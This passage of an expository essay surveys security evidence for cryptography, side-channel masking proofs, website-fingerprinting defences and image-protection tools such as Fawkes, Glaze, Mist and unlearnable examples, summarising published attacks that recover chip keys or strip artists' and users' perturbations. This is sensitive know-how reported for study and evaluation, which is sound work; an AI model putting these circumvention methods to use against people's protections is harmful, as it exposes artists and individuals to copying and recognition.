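Defenders of imperfect tools can also point out that even Carlini accepts some ciphers without a proof of security. These include AES, which encrypts data almost everywhere, and RSA, an older system for exchanging keys and signing messages. Practical hash functions, which compute a short fingerprint of a file, have no proof either. Most online banking depends on tools like these, so a missing proof is not enough reason to reject a tool.

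AES has earned trust in a way that Glaze has not. It has been a standard since 2001, and its published design has withstood every serious attack since, including extensive secret testing by the US National Security Agency, according to *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green on the blog Cryptography Engineering. In 2026, Carlini and Milad Nasr used about $100,000 worth of AI to improve the best attack of its kind on a weakened AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) reports a speed-up of 200 to 800 times. The attack does not affect the full cipher, and even against the weakened version it needs about 2^105 chosen blocks of text encrypted under one key, which would take some 20 trillion years to transmit at a terabyte per second.

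Other unproven schemes do fail, but cryptographers try to find the weaknesses before people depend on a scheme. Alongside the AES result, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The attack roughly halves HAWK's security in bits, so a forgery meant to take 2^128 steps would take about 2^64. HAWK was far along in the standardisation process, but Green now thinks it very unlikely to become a standard. Artists, by contrast, were already relying on Glaze when outsiders published the first attacks on it. Weaknesses also appeared in the cipher DES and the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 when they were already in use, and cryptographers began designing replacements.

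Ciphers also let the defender add a large security margin that the user barely notices. One extra bit in an AES-style key doubles the work of trying every key. But a stronger perturbation makes the picture look worse, and a small increase is not known to double the forger's work.

Carlini concludes that designers should discard a scheme once it shows any weakness, or repair it until it is strong again. That is good advice for a bank, which can switch to a better cipher. But an illustrator with a portfolio to show has no stronger scheme to switch to, and can only post with Glaze, post without it, or not post.

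## The case for guarantees under stated assumptions

People who design secure chips have more options than the illustrator. A bank card draws power whenever it encrypts something, and nobody can prove that its power use reveals nothing. But the designer can assume something about the signal, such as a minimum amount of noise, and prove a limit on what any attacker could learn if the assumption holds. The designer can then check that assumption by measuring the chip. Differential privacy needs less measuring, because the software generates the noise itself.

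*A Decade of Masking Security Proofs* (Masure, 2025) contrasts proofs of this kind with the usual industry practice, where testers attack a chip and must retest it whenever attacks improve. A proof doesn't go out of date in this way, but it may require much more protection than is needed against real attackers.

### Splitting a byte into shares

Masking is the main example. A masked device never handles a secret byte directly. To hide the byte 10110010, it draws a random byte, say 01101100, and computes the XOR of the two, which has a 1 wherever they differ. The random byte and the result, 11011110, are the two shares, and XORing them gives back the secret. For three shares, the device draws two random bytes and XORs both with the secret to get the third share.

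Someone who sees two of the three shares learns nothing about the secret, because each of the 256 possible secrets fits exactly one value of the missing share, and all 256 values are equally likely. The same holds for any number of shares as long as one is missing. This part of the argument assumes only that the random numbers are good and that the device draws new ones for every encryption.

However, the device has to process all the shares, and its power use depends slightly on each one, so the attacker gets noisy information about all of them.

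### Why the measurements multiply

The earlier device emits a secret bit plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. An attacker who averages 400 readings guesses the bit correctly 84% of the time. If the device instead splits the bit into two shares, draws them afresh for each run, and leaks each share with its own noise, averaging the readings of one share is useless, because that share is 0 half the time whatever the secret is. The attacker has to combine the two readings from each run, which also combines their noise, and needs about 160,000 runs to reach 84%. Each extra share multiplies the number of runs needed by about 400, so three shares require about 64 million.

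That factor depends on the noise. If the standard deviation is 1 instead of 10, the factor falls to about 5, and the attacker needs only about 120 runs to defeat three shares. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the attacker can read each share directly, and one run is enough for any practical number of shares.

Masure gives a general version. Let δ be the most that one reading can shift an attacker's beliefs about one share, on average. If the readings are independent, then readings of all d shares can shift the attacker's beliefs about the secret by at most

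2^(d−1) × δ^d.

For the noisy bit, δ is 0.02, because one reading raises the attacker's accuracy from 50% to 52%. The formula then limits accuracy to 50.08% with two shares and 50.0032% with three, for any attacker and any amount of training. Adding shares lowers this limit only if the chip leaks little enough to keep δ below one half.

### From one bit to a whole cipher

Chari and colleagues proved the first result of this kind in 1999. As *Masking against Side-Channel Attacks* (Prouff and Rivain, 2013) summarises it, the theorem covers one secret bit split into d shares, each observed through Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. To be nearly certain of the bit, an attacker needs at least about σ^d observations. For three shares and a standard deviation of 10, that is 1,000, far below the 64 million in the example, so the bound is correct but loose. The theorem also covers only stored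 shares, whereas a cipher has to compute with them.

*Private Circuits* (Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, 2003) showed how to compute with shares safely against an attacker who places needles on a chip and can read up to t wires in each clock cycle. The method replaces every wire with 2t + 1 wires that carry shares, and every gate with a small circuit that works on the shares. For a NOT gate, the circuit flips one share, which flips the secret. An AND gate is harder because the circuit must combine every share of one input with every share of the other, and the partial results could reveal the secret. Adding fresh random bits prevents this. A circuit of n gates grows to a size on the order of n × t².

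The designer of such a circuit has to predict how much it will leak, but not through which channel. Ishai and colleagues list power use, radiation, magnetic fields and sound as channels that attackers have exploited, and call the undiscovered ones a "risk of the unknown". Shielding a chip against one channel doesn't protect it against others, whereas their proof covers any channel that reveals at most t wires at a time. Power use doesn't fit that limit well, since a power measurement picks up a faint signal from every wire.

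Prouff and Rivain therefore assumed that every step of the cipher leaks noisy information. They proved that one encryption reveals at most 1/ω^d of information about the key and message, where d is again the number of shares and ω measures the noise, which they assumed the designer can increase. Their proof needed a component that redraws the shares without leaking at all, which they acknowledged as a limitation. Duc, Dziembowski and Faust (2014), in *Unifying Leakage Models*, removed the need for this component and extended the proof to attackers who see the device encrypt messages that are not random.

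Duc and colleagues did this by relating noisy readings to needle probes. They considered an imagined attacker who, for each wire, either sees its exact value, with some small probability, or sees nothing. This attacker could reproduce the readings of a real chip by adding noise, and so is at least as well off as a real attacker. To learn anything about the secret, the imagined attacker must see the values of at least as many wires as there are shares, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as shares are added.

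The theorem has a very strict noise requirement. In Masure's version of the bound for a whole cipher, δ is multiplied by the size of the circuit, by the number of possible values of a share, and by a factor that grows with the number of shares. A small circuit might have 1,000 operations, and a byte has 256 values. Even without the last factor, δ must be below about 1 in 256,000 for the theorem to limit the attacker at all, while the very noisy bit above has a δ of 1 in 50. Masure adds that nobody can remove these factors without further assumptions about the circuit. The theorem shows that shares help exponentially once there is enough noise, but it may not give a designer a usable number of measurements for a particular chip.

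For a single masked value, the theory is closer to what a testing laboratory needs. In *Maximal Leakage of Masked Implementations Using Mrs. Gerber's Lemma for Min-Entropy*, Béguinot, Liu and colleagues (2023) use only the amount each share leaks to put an upper limit on the success of any attack. An evaluator could try to measure that leakage one share at a time.

The proofs can also contain mistakes. *Formal Verification of Probing Security via Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that researchers have found flaws in several handwritten proofs for masked algorithms, which is why others now develop software to check them.

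### How real chips break the assumptions

Independence can fail through an operation as ordinary as overwriting a register. Suppose a chip stores the share 01101100 in a register and then overwrites it with the other share, 11011110. Changing a bit takes power, so the power use depends on how many bits change. The bits that change are those where the shares differ, and the pattern of differences is the secret, 10110010. It has four 1s, so four bits change. The attacker can learn about the secret from one moment in the recording, as if the designer had never split it.

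*Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (Tattikota and Immler, 2026) cites a theorem that a scheme that resists any d probes when only stored values leak may resist only half as many, rounded down, when transitions between values leak too. Three shares may therefore give only the protection expected of two, and two shares may give none. Electrical coupling between parts of a chip can also make shares leak together.

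Tattikota and Immler's own example is the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. In July 2025 the company invited the public to extract key material from a hardened AES-256 program on the chip. The challenge went unsolved for more than a year, even though Raspberry Pi removed some of the protections in February 2026. Tattikota and Immler then recovered every key byte, using a median of about 1.1 million power recordings. Making that many recordings takes about five hours at their rate of 59 a second. They expect the attack to work on the fully protected version after some extra processing, but have not tried it.

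The program used what its designers call "2.5" shares. Each byte of the cipher's working data had two shares of its own and a third common to all the bytes. The proofs require independent shares, so the guarantee for three shares never applied, and the designers' report did not state a formal security level. The designers also seem to have measured the chip with a recorder that was too slow for its clock. Tattikota and Immler used a faster oscilloscope and, with a standard statistical test, immediately found leakage that even two independent shares should have prevented.

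They also trained a neural network to distinguish recordings made with a fixed input from recordings made with random inputs. After five passes over the data, the network had found leakage in the first key step, the shuffling step and every round of the cipher. They extracted the key with a statistical method that doesn't require training on a device whose key is known. They did much of the work with the help of the AI model Claude, but had to provide the engineering and the main ideas themselves.

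Most deep-learning attacks assume that the attacker can train on a similar device with a known key. Researchers often compare them on ASCAD, a public collection of electromagnetic recordings of AES-128 with two shares on an 8-bit ATMega8515 chip. The version with a fixed key has 50,000 recordings for training and 10,000 for the attack, according to *Machine Learning-Based AES Key Recovery via Side-Channel Analysis on the ASCAD Dataset* (2025). *A Simple Transformer Pipeline for Full-Key Side-Channel Attacks on Uncropped Datasets* (2026) matched or improved on earlier results on two versions of ASCAD and a third dataset, using the type of network behind language models. These attacks don't contradict the theory, because all three datasets use only two shares and the theory doesn't guarantee that two shares will withstand an attacker who combines them. Ledger Donjon's *A Second-Order Side-Channel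 Attack on Masked Kyber768* reports the same outcome for a newer encryption scheme, where masking stopped attacks that look at one point of the recording at a time but not an attack that combined two points.

More shares also make training harder. Rousselot, Heydemann and colleagues (2025), in *Scoop*, found that masking causes a network to stall early in training. This makes sense because an incomplete set of shares reveals nothing, so a network that has found only some of the right points still does no better than guessing. But no theorem guarantees that the stall will last. On simulated recordings, their new training algorithm reduced training time by as much as removing one share would have. A designer who counts on slow training is relying on obfuscation, even if the minimum number of measurements is proven.

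Evaluators can make the opposite mistake and declare a sound chip broken. ASCADv2, a harder dataset, combines more shares with a shuffled order of operations, and a recent attack appeared to defeat it. *Is it Really Broken?* (2026), by the same group, showed that the attack's network had exploited a bias in how often different intermediate values occurred and had learned nothing from the chip's leakage. The usual measures of success had not revealed this.

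Deep learning also gives designers a better way to look for broken assumptions. *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (2025) warns that many security tests were designed when attacks could not handle long recordings, and uses neural networks to find the moments when a chip leaks. *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-Based Side-Channel Analysis* examines the internals of trained attack networks and recovers the secret random masks, which can help an evaluator see what went wrong. Neither method can show that a chip has no other leaks.

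### Estimating the lowest possible error

Statisticians have a similar approach for data that nobody can model from physics. Website fingerprinting is an attack on people who browse through Tor, a network that encrypts traffic and hides which sites they visit. An eavesdropper can't read the packets, but can record their timing and direction and train a classifier to recognise pages from them. Defences add dummy packets or delays. Cherubin (2017) asked in *Bayes, not Naïve* how low any classifier's error could go on the defended traffic.

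This minimum is called the Bayes error. For one report from the earlier device with randomised response, it is 25%. For web traffic nobody knows the true probabilities, so Cherubin estimated the Bayes error from recordings. The method uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each new recording like the most similar one in its training data. If E is its error and L is the number of pages, then with unlimited data

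Bayes error ≥ (L − 1)/L × (1 − √(1 − E × L/(L − 1))).

With 100 pages, for instance, a nearest-neighbour error of 73% means that no classifier can get below about 48%.

Cherubin estimated an attacker's minimum error using 90 recordings of each of 100 pages, where random guessing is wrong 99% of the time. The estimate was 6.2% for ordinary Tor traffic and 48.6% with WTF-PAD, which fills gaps in the traffic with dummy packets. It was 69.0% with Tamaraw, which sends packets at fixed intervals and makes pages take more than four times as long to load.

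By this estimate, no attacker should identify more than 51.4% of pages behind WTF-PAD. But *Mockingbird* (Rahman, Imani and colleagues, 2019) reports that a later deep-learning attack reached 90%. That attack used a different dataset, with 1,000 recordings per site, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, 90% would be very surprising if the true ceiling were near 51%.

Cherubin had stated that the estimate covers only attackers who summarise each recording with a chosen list of features, such as the number of incoming packets. This probably explains the gap, because a deep network can learn its own features. Cherubin suspected that features were approaching their limit, because those from 2014 did nearly as well against most defences as those from 2016. Against WTF-PAD, however, the estimated minimum error had fallen with every new set of features, from 69.8% for the 2006 set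 to 48.6%.

The estimate also needs enough data. Summarising a recording can't add information, so the estimate from the raw traffic should have been the lowest. It was higher than the best estimates from features, which indicates that 9,000 recordings were too few. Proving how many would be enough requires stronger assumptions than that the recordings are independent and come from the same source.

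Masking shows how far off such an estimate can be. When one secret bit is split into 20 one-bit shares, there are about a million possible patterns. Even if the attacker sees all 20 shares without noise, the most similar of 1,000 examples differs in several bits and is no help. The nearest-neighbour classifier does no better than guessing, so the estimated minimum error is 50%, but an attacker who thinks to XOR the shares recovers the secret every time.

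A limit that follows from a defence's design doesn't have this weakness. Walkie-Talkie, another defence for Tor, makes paired sites produce the same traffic, which limits any classifier to 50% accuracy. Rahman and colleagues report that the attack that reached 90% accuracy against WTF-PAD reached only 49.7% against Walkie-Talkie, although the correct site was among its top two guesses 98.4% of the time.

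## Who moves last: photographs and artworks published once

A masked chip draws new random shares for every encryption, so an attacker who learned yesterday's shares would know nothing about today's. A photograph on a public website has a single perturbation. Once a company downloads the photograph, the person who posted it can't change the perturbation in that copy, but the company can train new models on the copy for as long as it keeps it.

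The Glaze team describes protection as a continuing contest in which each side responds to the other. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that once pictures are online, only the facial recognition company can respond. They tested the argument on Fawkes and LowKey, two tools people use on their photographs before posting them.

### How Fawkes and LowKey mislead a recogniser

A facial recognition model turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Pictures of the same person get embeddings that are close together. To name a new face, a typical system finds the stored picture with the nearest embedding and returns the name attached to it.

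Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, like a point on a map, with Alice's real face at (1, 1) and Bob's at (4, 1). If Alice posts ordinary pictures, a security camera's photograph of her lands near them. If she posts pictures with a perturbation that moves them to (6, 5), they lie 6.4 units from her real face. Bob's pictures are only 3 units from it, so the system identifies her as Bob. This works without any change to the camera's photograph, which Alice can't alter.

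Both tools compute the perturbation on surrogate models. Fawkes 0.3, the first public version, came out in July 2020 and used the surrogate WebFace. Fawkes 1.0 followed in April 2021 with a newer surrogate, Celeb1M. LowKey dates from January 2021 and uses several surrogates at once. According to *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026), which proposes a later tool, using several surrogates helps LowKey mislead unfamiliar models but may leave visible marks, while Fawkes works poorly after common changes to an image.

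### A static game and a dynamic one

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the usual test of such tools as a static game. The user perturbs some pictures, and the company trains one model on them and uses it to try to identify the user in an unperturbed photograph. The user wins if the model fails and the perturbation is small enough. The test doesn't measure whether the perturbed pictures would also defeat a model the company trains later.

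In each round of their dynamic game, users post new pictures with whatever tool they have by then, and the company adds them to its collection and retrains. Both sides may change their methods between rounds, but the company keeps everything from earlier rounds. Suppose Alice posts 40 pictures with Fawkes 0.3 in 2020 and another 40 with a much better tool in 2022. If the company gets a model in 2023 that defeats Fawkes 0.3, it can train on the 2020 pictures alone, without having to defeat the better tool.

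The old pictures stay useful because faces change slowly. A model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise the same person at 30. Alice's perturbation therefore has to mislead every model that companies build over a decade or more. If there is a 20% chance each year that a new model recognises her despite the perturbation, the chance that it protects her for ten years is 11%.

The company also knows more than Alice. A tool for the general public has to be easy to obtain, so the company can run it on any pictures it likes and study the results. The company's own model is private, so Alice may never find out whether her protection worked.

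### A company that studies the tool

For their main experiment, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, one person "posted" 70% of their pictures, all protected with one of the tools at its strongest setting. The other 529 people posted theirs unprotected. The recogniser then tried to name the protected person in their remaining pictures, which had no perturbation. The researchers repeated this with 20 people and averaged the error rates.

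Both tools worked against a standard WebFace model, which failed to name protected people 55–77% of the time, depending on the tool and version, compared with 8% for people without protection. The researchers then trained the model further on protected and unprotected pictures of 265 other people from the collection. After that, its error rate for protected people was no higher than for the average person. The result held for LowKey and both versions of Fawkes, and also on a second collection, of 150 celebrities, that was not used in the training.

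A company could get a similar result without trying. Many people who use such a tool will also have unprotected pictures online, because they forgot a few or a friend posted some. Training a model on both kinds under the same name pushes it to learn that they show the same face.

Companies can also find out who uses the tools. A detector trained on pictures of 25 people and tested on 20 others caught 99.8% of the protected pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were protected. A detector trained only on Fawkes pictures recognised LowKey pictures with 99.4% accuracy, but one trained only on LowKey pictures missed more than half of the Fawkes pictures. Detection can itself harm users, because the police might take a special interest in people who try to avoid recognition.

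### A company that only waits

The second kind of company in the study knows nothing about either tool and just adopts newer models. It hardly had to wait to defeat Fawkes 0.3, which made a substantial difference only to its own surrogate model. Fawkes 1.0 was much better, producing a 100% error rate on Celeb1M and working against several older models. But it failed against the newer MagFace and against a version of CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces. LowKey worked against MagFace but did badly against the adapted CLIP.

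The evidence that waiting helps the attacker is stronger for Fawkes than for LowKey. Even so, MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0, so the updated tool failed against a model that already existed. That is a weakness in Fawkes, but it doesn't show what time alone would do. CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey, and the researchers knew of no facial recognition system built on it. When they first adapted it to faces, it exceeded 95% accuracy but lost most of its resistance to the tools. The version that kept its resistance was 92% accurate, and its error rate for people who used LowKey was 16%, still about twice the rate for others. A company that only wanted the most accurate recogniser might not have chosen that version, although the researchers showed that it could be paired with MagFace without losing accuracy.

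A separate experiment covers a longer period and uses images of everyday objects instead of faces. The researchers perturbed the images to mislead four well-known classifiers available in 2015. The share of images for which the classifiers' top five guesses included the right answer fell from 93% to zero. On the same perturbed images, a model from December 2015 scored 36% and one from October 2020 scored 86%, against 97% on clean images. Some models from 2019 did worse than one from 2018. These perturbations also altered the images that the models had to classify, not their training data. Even so, nobody had designed the later models to resist these particular perturbations, and most of the effect had gone within five years.

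### Why an update does not help old pictures

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there is no arms race, because a better tool does not restore the protection that a better model has taken away. They tested this with a person who had protected half their pictures with Fawkes 0.3 and the other half with Fawkes 1.0. Celeb1M misidentified that person only 6% of the time, compared with every time when all the pictures were protected with Fawkes 1.0. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads by the month version 1.0 came out, and the update could do little for those users if a company had already collected their pictures.

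The nearest-embedding rule explains the 6%, because a new photograph of Alice can be matched to her if just one stored picture of her is close by, and the half with the old perturbation supplied plenty. For the same reason, a single unprotected picture among many protected ones greatly weakened the protection. A wedding guest who posts an unprotected photograph of Alice can therefore undo her protection entirely. Even if every picture is protected, some may fail. If Alice posts 50 pictures and each has a 95% chance of misleading a future model, the chance that all 50 do so is only 8%, assuming they succeed or fail independently. Pictures with the same kind of perturbation will often fail together, so her chances may be better.

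Most adults already had unprotected pictures online before the first protective tools existed. A company can train on those pictures alone, so even a perfect tool released today would not help these adults. A child with no pictures online is in a better position, but only if relatives, schools and friends also protect every picture of the child that they post.

Some of the study's limits favoured the company. The collections were curated and only one person at a time used a tool, whereas a real company has to cope with messy data and perhaps with many protected people. Other limits favoured the user. The researchers counted only the recogniser's first guess, though the police might be willing to look through 50 candidates. The pictures were already cropped and straightened, so the perturbations didn't have to survive unknown processing. These details affect the error rates but not the order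 of moves. That order only gives the company an opportunity, and whether a model arrives that can exploit it is an empirical question.

### What ordinary processing does

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined the processing that the earlier study had left out. A working recogniser finds the face in a photograph, then straightens and crops it. The designers of most recent protection methods had instead tested them on a shrunken copy of the whole photograph or on a rough crop. Parlayıcı and colleagues put the same protected photographs through both procedures and counted how many no longer matched an unprotected photograph of the same person.

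On three modern recognisers, the share of photographs protected by a standard method fell from 40.9% to 1.9% under realistic processing. For a stronger method, developed earlier by the same researchers, it fell from 75.5% to 35.1%. Nobody had retrained a recogniser or tried to defeat the protection. The gap also appeared on Face++, a commercial service, where the standard method's protection rate was 72% under the usual test but an estimated 13.1% based on the service's own scores.

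The same study reports the best recent result for people who want to protect their photographs. When Parlayıcı and colleagues computed the perturbations with realistic processing in mind, protection on the three modern recognisers rose to 47.3% for the standard method and 83.9% for the stronger one. LowKey's designers had already accounted for processing in 2021, but later designers mostly did not. Careful design can clearly do much better than the methods people have been publishing. But the improvement can help only with photographs that nobody has posted yet, and the recognisers in this test had not trained on the new perturbations. Fawkes and LowKey lost their advantage when recognisers trained on theirs.

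### Secret randomness for each user

Everyone who uses Fawkes runs the same program, so a company can run it on other people's pictures and use the results to train a model that also recognises Alice in hers. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a tool might prevent this by giving each user secret randomness. Alice's perturbations would then depend on something like a key, and a model trained on Bob's would learn nothing useful about hers. Existing tools don't achieve this, and it is an open problem whether any tool could.

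There is some reason to doubt that secret randomness would help. The detector that had seen only Fawkes recognised LowKey almost perfectly, so even separately written programs can leave similar traces, and two users of one program might leave traces that are more alike still. But detecting a perturbation is easier than recognising the face behind it, and the detector that had seen only LowKey did poorly on Fawkes, so perturbations can differ in ways that matter. In any case, secret randomness would only stop a company from studying the tool. The company could still wait for a model insensitive to such perturbations, and it would not need anybody's key to use one.

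### When the person can respond

The order reverses when people alter their appearance in front of a camera instead of altering pictures in advance. The survey by Zhang and colleagues includes an early demonstration that a printed pair of glasses can fool a recogniser. The camera's operator has already chosen a model, and the wearer can try a different pair if the operator updates the model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore say that this kind of evasion favours the person. The designers of the image-classifier defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 had the same disadvantage as the camera's operator, because they had to commit to a defence before anyone attacked it.

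The wearer's advantage has limits. Few people can test their glasses on the police's model before going out. An operator that keeps the recording can also run a newer model on it a year later. The wearer can't change the glasses in the recording, and so is in the same position as someone who posted a photograph.

### What viewers thought of the copies

Artists face the same order of moves, but success is harder to measure because there is no database for checking whether a picture is in somebody's style, so Hönig and colleagues asked people to judge. They used Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth to protect work by five historical and five contemporary artists. Mist, like Glaze, changes how an image generator represents a picture internally. Anti-DreamBooth was meant to stop people from generating fake pictures of a particular person, but it also hinders style copying.

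A generator trained on each artist's pictures then produced new ones for ten prompts, such as "a shoe". Five paid raters compared each copy made from protected art with a copy made from the same artist's unprotected art, judging quality in one study and style in another. The score is the share of votes for the copy made from protected art. A score near 0% means the protection works very well, and 50% means raters had no preference, so the protection achieved nothing.

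With the best of the four circumvention methods, the median artist's score was above 40% for each tool. Against Glaze, the score was 30% even when the forger made no attempt to get round it. Its designers' own evaluation had implied at most 10%. The Glaze team had earlier objected that cleaning a picture helps little unless the generator has already learned the artist's style well. But in this study the best method scored about the same for historical artists (42.2%) as for contemporary ones (43.5%).

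Hönig and colleagues also let the forger pick the most successful of the four results for each prompt, and these did at least as well as copies from unprotected art. That comparison favours the forger, because if all five pictures were equally good, one of the four from protected art would be the best four times in five by chance. A forger with unprotected art could also make four attempts and keep the best. The score for a single method is a fairer measure, and it suggests that the tools still had a small effect. That effect would help an artist little, because a customer who prefers the better copy only slightly more than half the time may well accept either.

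The raters were not artists. Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to join a study that might expose weaknesses in tools they valued. Hönig and colleagues argue that the people who buy digital art aren't usually experts either. The study also tested forgeries of only ten artists' styles, a small sample for tools whose effect varies so much. Some of the apparent protection may not have come from the tools, since forgers did worst with artists whose style the generator copied badly even from unprotected pictures.

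### Glaze 2.1 and LightShed

The study tested version 1.1.1 of Glaze. Version 2.0 came out after the user study had ended, and Hönig and colleagues found that it did not stop their methods either. The Glaze team then released version 2.1, which it had adjusted specifically to resist the most effective of those methods. After testing it on detailed photographs, heavily textured art and art with smooth gradients, the team concluded that it protects better than earlier versions. Smooth styles remained the most exposed, especially those that generators already reproduce well, such as anime. The team published sample images but no success rates, so its results do not show how far version 2.1 would have lowered the scores of 40% and above.

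A new version of a protection tool can't protect copies that forgers already have. But artists have one advantage over people who want to hide their faces, because an artist's style can change a good deal in ten years. Protecting new work may therefore still be worthwhile after the old protection fails.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an attacker can learn from a public tool. The researchers trained their program on pictures that they had protected themselves, which enabled it to detect 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without wrongly flagging any clean ones. If those rates held outside the laboratory, a company with 10,000 Nightshade pictures in its collection would miss about two. A single model could also detect pictures protected by several tools, so a company wouldn't necessarily need a new detector for each.

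Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) offer an explanation in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*. The changes Glaze and Nightshade make to a picture follow its content and have a regular structure, which people overlook but a trained model can detect. Using one tool after the other made the changes easier to detect, so an artist who applies both for extra safety may be helping a company pick out protected pictures.

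Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of LightShed's developers, told the University of Cambridge that he and his colleagues saw "a chance to co-evolve defenses". By then people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times in total.

### Newer models against older protection

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested the waiting strategy more broadly on images, using general-purpose image models against six protection schemes, including Mist but not Glaze or Nightshade. The models weakened all six schemes, although nobody had built them to defeat protection and the researchers did not adapt them to any scheme. Newer, larger models generally did better. One of the schemes, UnGANable, is meant to stop people from manipulating portraits, and it blocked every attempt in the researchers' sample until they applied the image models.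 Stable Diffusion 1.5 made 63% of the portraits usable again, and the more recent Stable Diffusion 3 did so for 78%.

The researchers tested Mist on 19 paintings by Van Gogh. An automatic classifier placed Van Gogh among its three most likely artists for only 1.3% of copies made from the protected paintings. After the researchers treated those paintings with a general-purpose model, the figure rose to 74.6%, though Van Gogh was the classifier's first choice for only 4.1%. Hönig and colleagues consider automatic measures of style unreliable. Both studies found that Mist can be overcome, but the human ratings are better evidence of how good the copies look.

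Pleimling and colleagues stress that the protecting party "has only one chance". They gave that party the unusual advantage of knowing exactly which model the attacker would use, so that it could design the perturbation for that model. When they redesigned UnGANable in this way, it still protected only 17% of pictures in a test of 17. A similar redesign of another scheme, meant to trace the use of artists' pictures in training, failed completely. Someone posting a picture today would need stronger protection than this, without knowing which models will exist in five years.

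One result in the same study that seems to favour Mist is hard to interpret. Fifteen participants compared generated pictures of cats, and in more than 85% of comparisons they preferred those made from unprotected images to those made from images that LightShed had processed to remove Mist. Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed doesn't work against Mist. Yet the participants showed no significant preference in quality between pictures made from unprotected images and those made from images with Mist still in place. Either the study was too small to detect Mist's effect or there was little effect to remove. The participants may have disliked the pictures made from processed images because LightShed had damaged those images.

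New kinds of model create another difficulty, because someone who protects a picture has to guess how others will misuse it. *IPV-Bench* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five protections against four models that turn a still image into a video. Two of the protections were designed for this purpose, while Mist and the other two came from work on still images. Even though the attacker did not adapt, only four of the 20 combinations had an effect distinguishable from chance variation, and none of the protections affected the one commercial model. Mist accounted for two of the four successes, but it also damaged the pictures most. On two of the video models, random noise of the same strength did at least as well as every protection.

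Researchers keep producing new tools. *StyleProtect* (2025), for instance, reports stronger protection of artistic style than Glaze, again on automatic measures. Zhang and colleagues classify both tools as "non-adaptive" and observe that protection claims most often fail when the attacker knows about the protection. For pictures already collected, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues look to legislation, which, unlike a new perturbation, can apply to old pictures, for example by requiring a company to delete them.

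## Whether protection of training data can be certified

Fawkes, Glaze and Mist had no proof that their protection would hold, and each lost much of its effect once somebody retrained a model or cleaned the pictures. Researchers have tried to provide such a proof for a related protection, unlearnable examples, which are training data with perturbations meant to make a model trained on them perform badly on clean data. A useful proof would show an upper limit on how well such a model could perform, even if the data owner knows nothing about the model.

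### How the perturbation misleads training

Suppose a website publishes thousands of labelled pictures of cats and dogs, and adds one faint pattern to every cat picture and another to every dog picture. A model that trains on them can get every label right from the patterns alone, which is much easier than learning what cats look like. Its training error soon falls to almost nothing, so further training changes little. A clean photograph of a cat has no pattern, so the model does little better than guess.

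To find such patterns, the owner usually trains a surrogate model and adjusts the pixels to make the surrogate's training error as small as possible. Each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, showed that even a linear classifier, which only multiplies pixel values by weights and adds them up, can serve as the surrogate. They perturbed CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, in about 40 seconds. A network trained on the clean collection classified 92.1% of clean test pictures correctly, and one trained on the perturbed collection classified 12.8% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

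They also checked what the second network had learned by adding perturbations computed for randomly chosen training pictures to clean test pictures. In 96.4% of cases the network gave the perturbation's label, whatever the picture showed.

### What other training methods recover

The protection works only while the pattern is easier to learn than the content, which depends on how the attacker trains. A network trained from scratch starts without any learned features of cats. But attackers often start from a model trained on a large photo collection, because this saves time and labelled data. Such a model already responds to the visible features of animals and vehicles, so further training only has to connect those features with the labels.

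Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, tested six existing protection methods against pretrained networks. One method held a network trained from scratch to 10.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a pretrained network reached 82.7%, close to the 84.1% it achieved with unprotected pictures. With the other five methods, the pretrained network reached between 23% and 74%. As the researchers replaced more of the network's pretrained layers with untrained ones, the protection gradually returned.

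The early layers seem to matter most. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) kept some pretrained layers fixed while the rest of the network trained on protected pictures. With one protection method, accuracy was 12.4% when they fixed the last two of the network's four blocks and 79.3% when they fixed the first two. Their explanation is that pretrained early layers respond to the structure of natural images and filter out perturbations that lack it. An owner can compute perturbations against a particular pretrained model, but these worked poorly against other pretrained weights, so the owner would have to guess which model the attacker will download.

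Adversarial training protected image classifiers better than most defences, but here it helps the attacker because it teaches a model to rely less on faint patterns. It restored accuracy to 79.3% on pictures protected with the linear classifier's perturbations, compared with 80.6% for the same training on clean pictures. A milder version reached 83.4%. The attacker's accuracy is still about nine points below that of ordinary training on clean data, and the attack needs far more computing time, which Liu and colleagues count as a practical victory for the defence. They concede that protected pictures keep their visible features, so "there will always be ways for models to relearn from them".

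Researchers keep designing better perturbations. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 earlier methods against seven countermeasures. One countermeasure, based on image compression, restored accuracy to between 78% and 82% for 11 of the 12. The paper's own method, which alters colours as well as fine detail, held accuracy to 28.9% against that countermeasure, but a different one raised it to 57.5% and a combined one to 68.0%. Li, Xu and colleagues also designed a new perturbation, which cut their pretrained network's accuracy to 14.4%, but heavy compression brought it back to 68.1%. These improved methods are still obfuscation, because nobody has shown that an untried countermeasure would restore no more accuracy.

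### A certificate for nearby models

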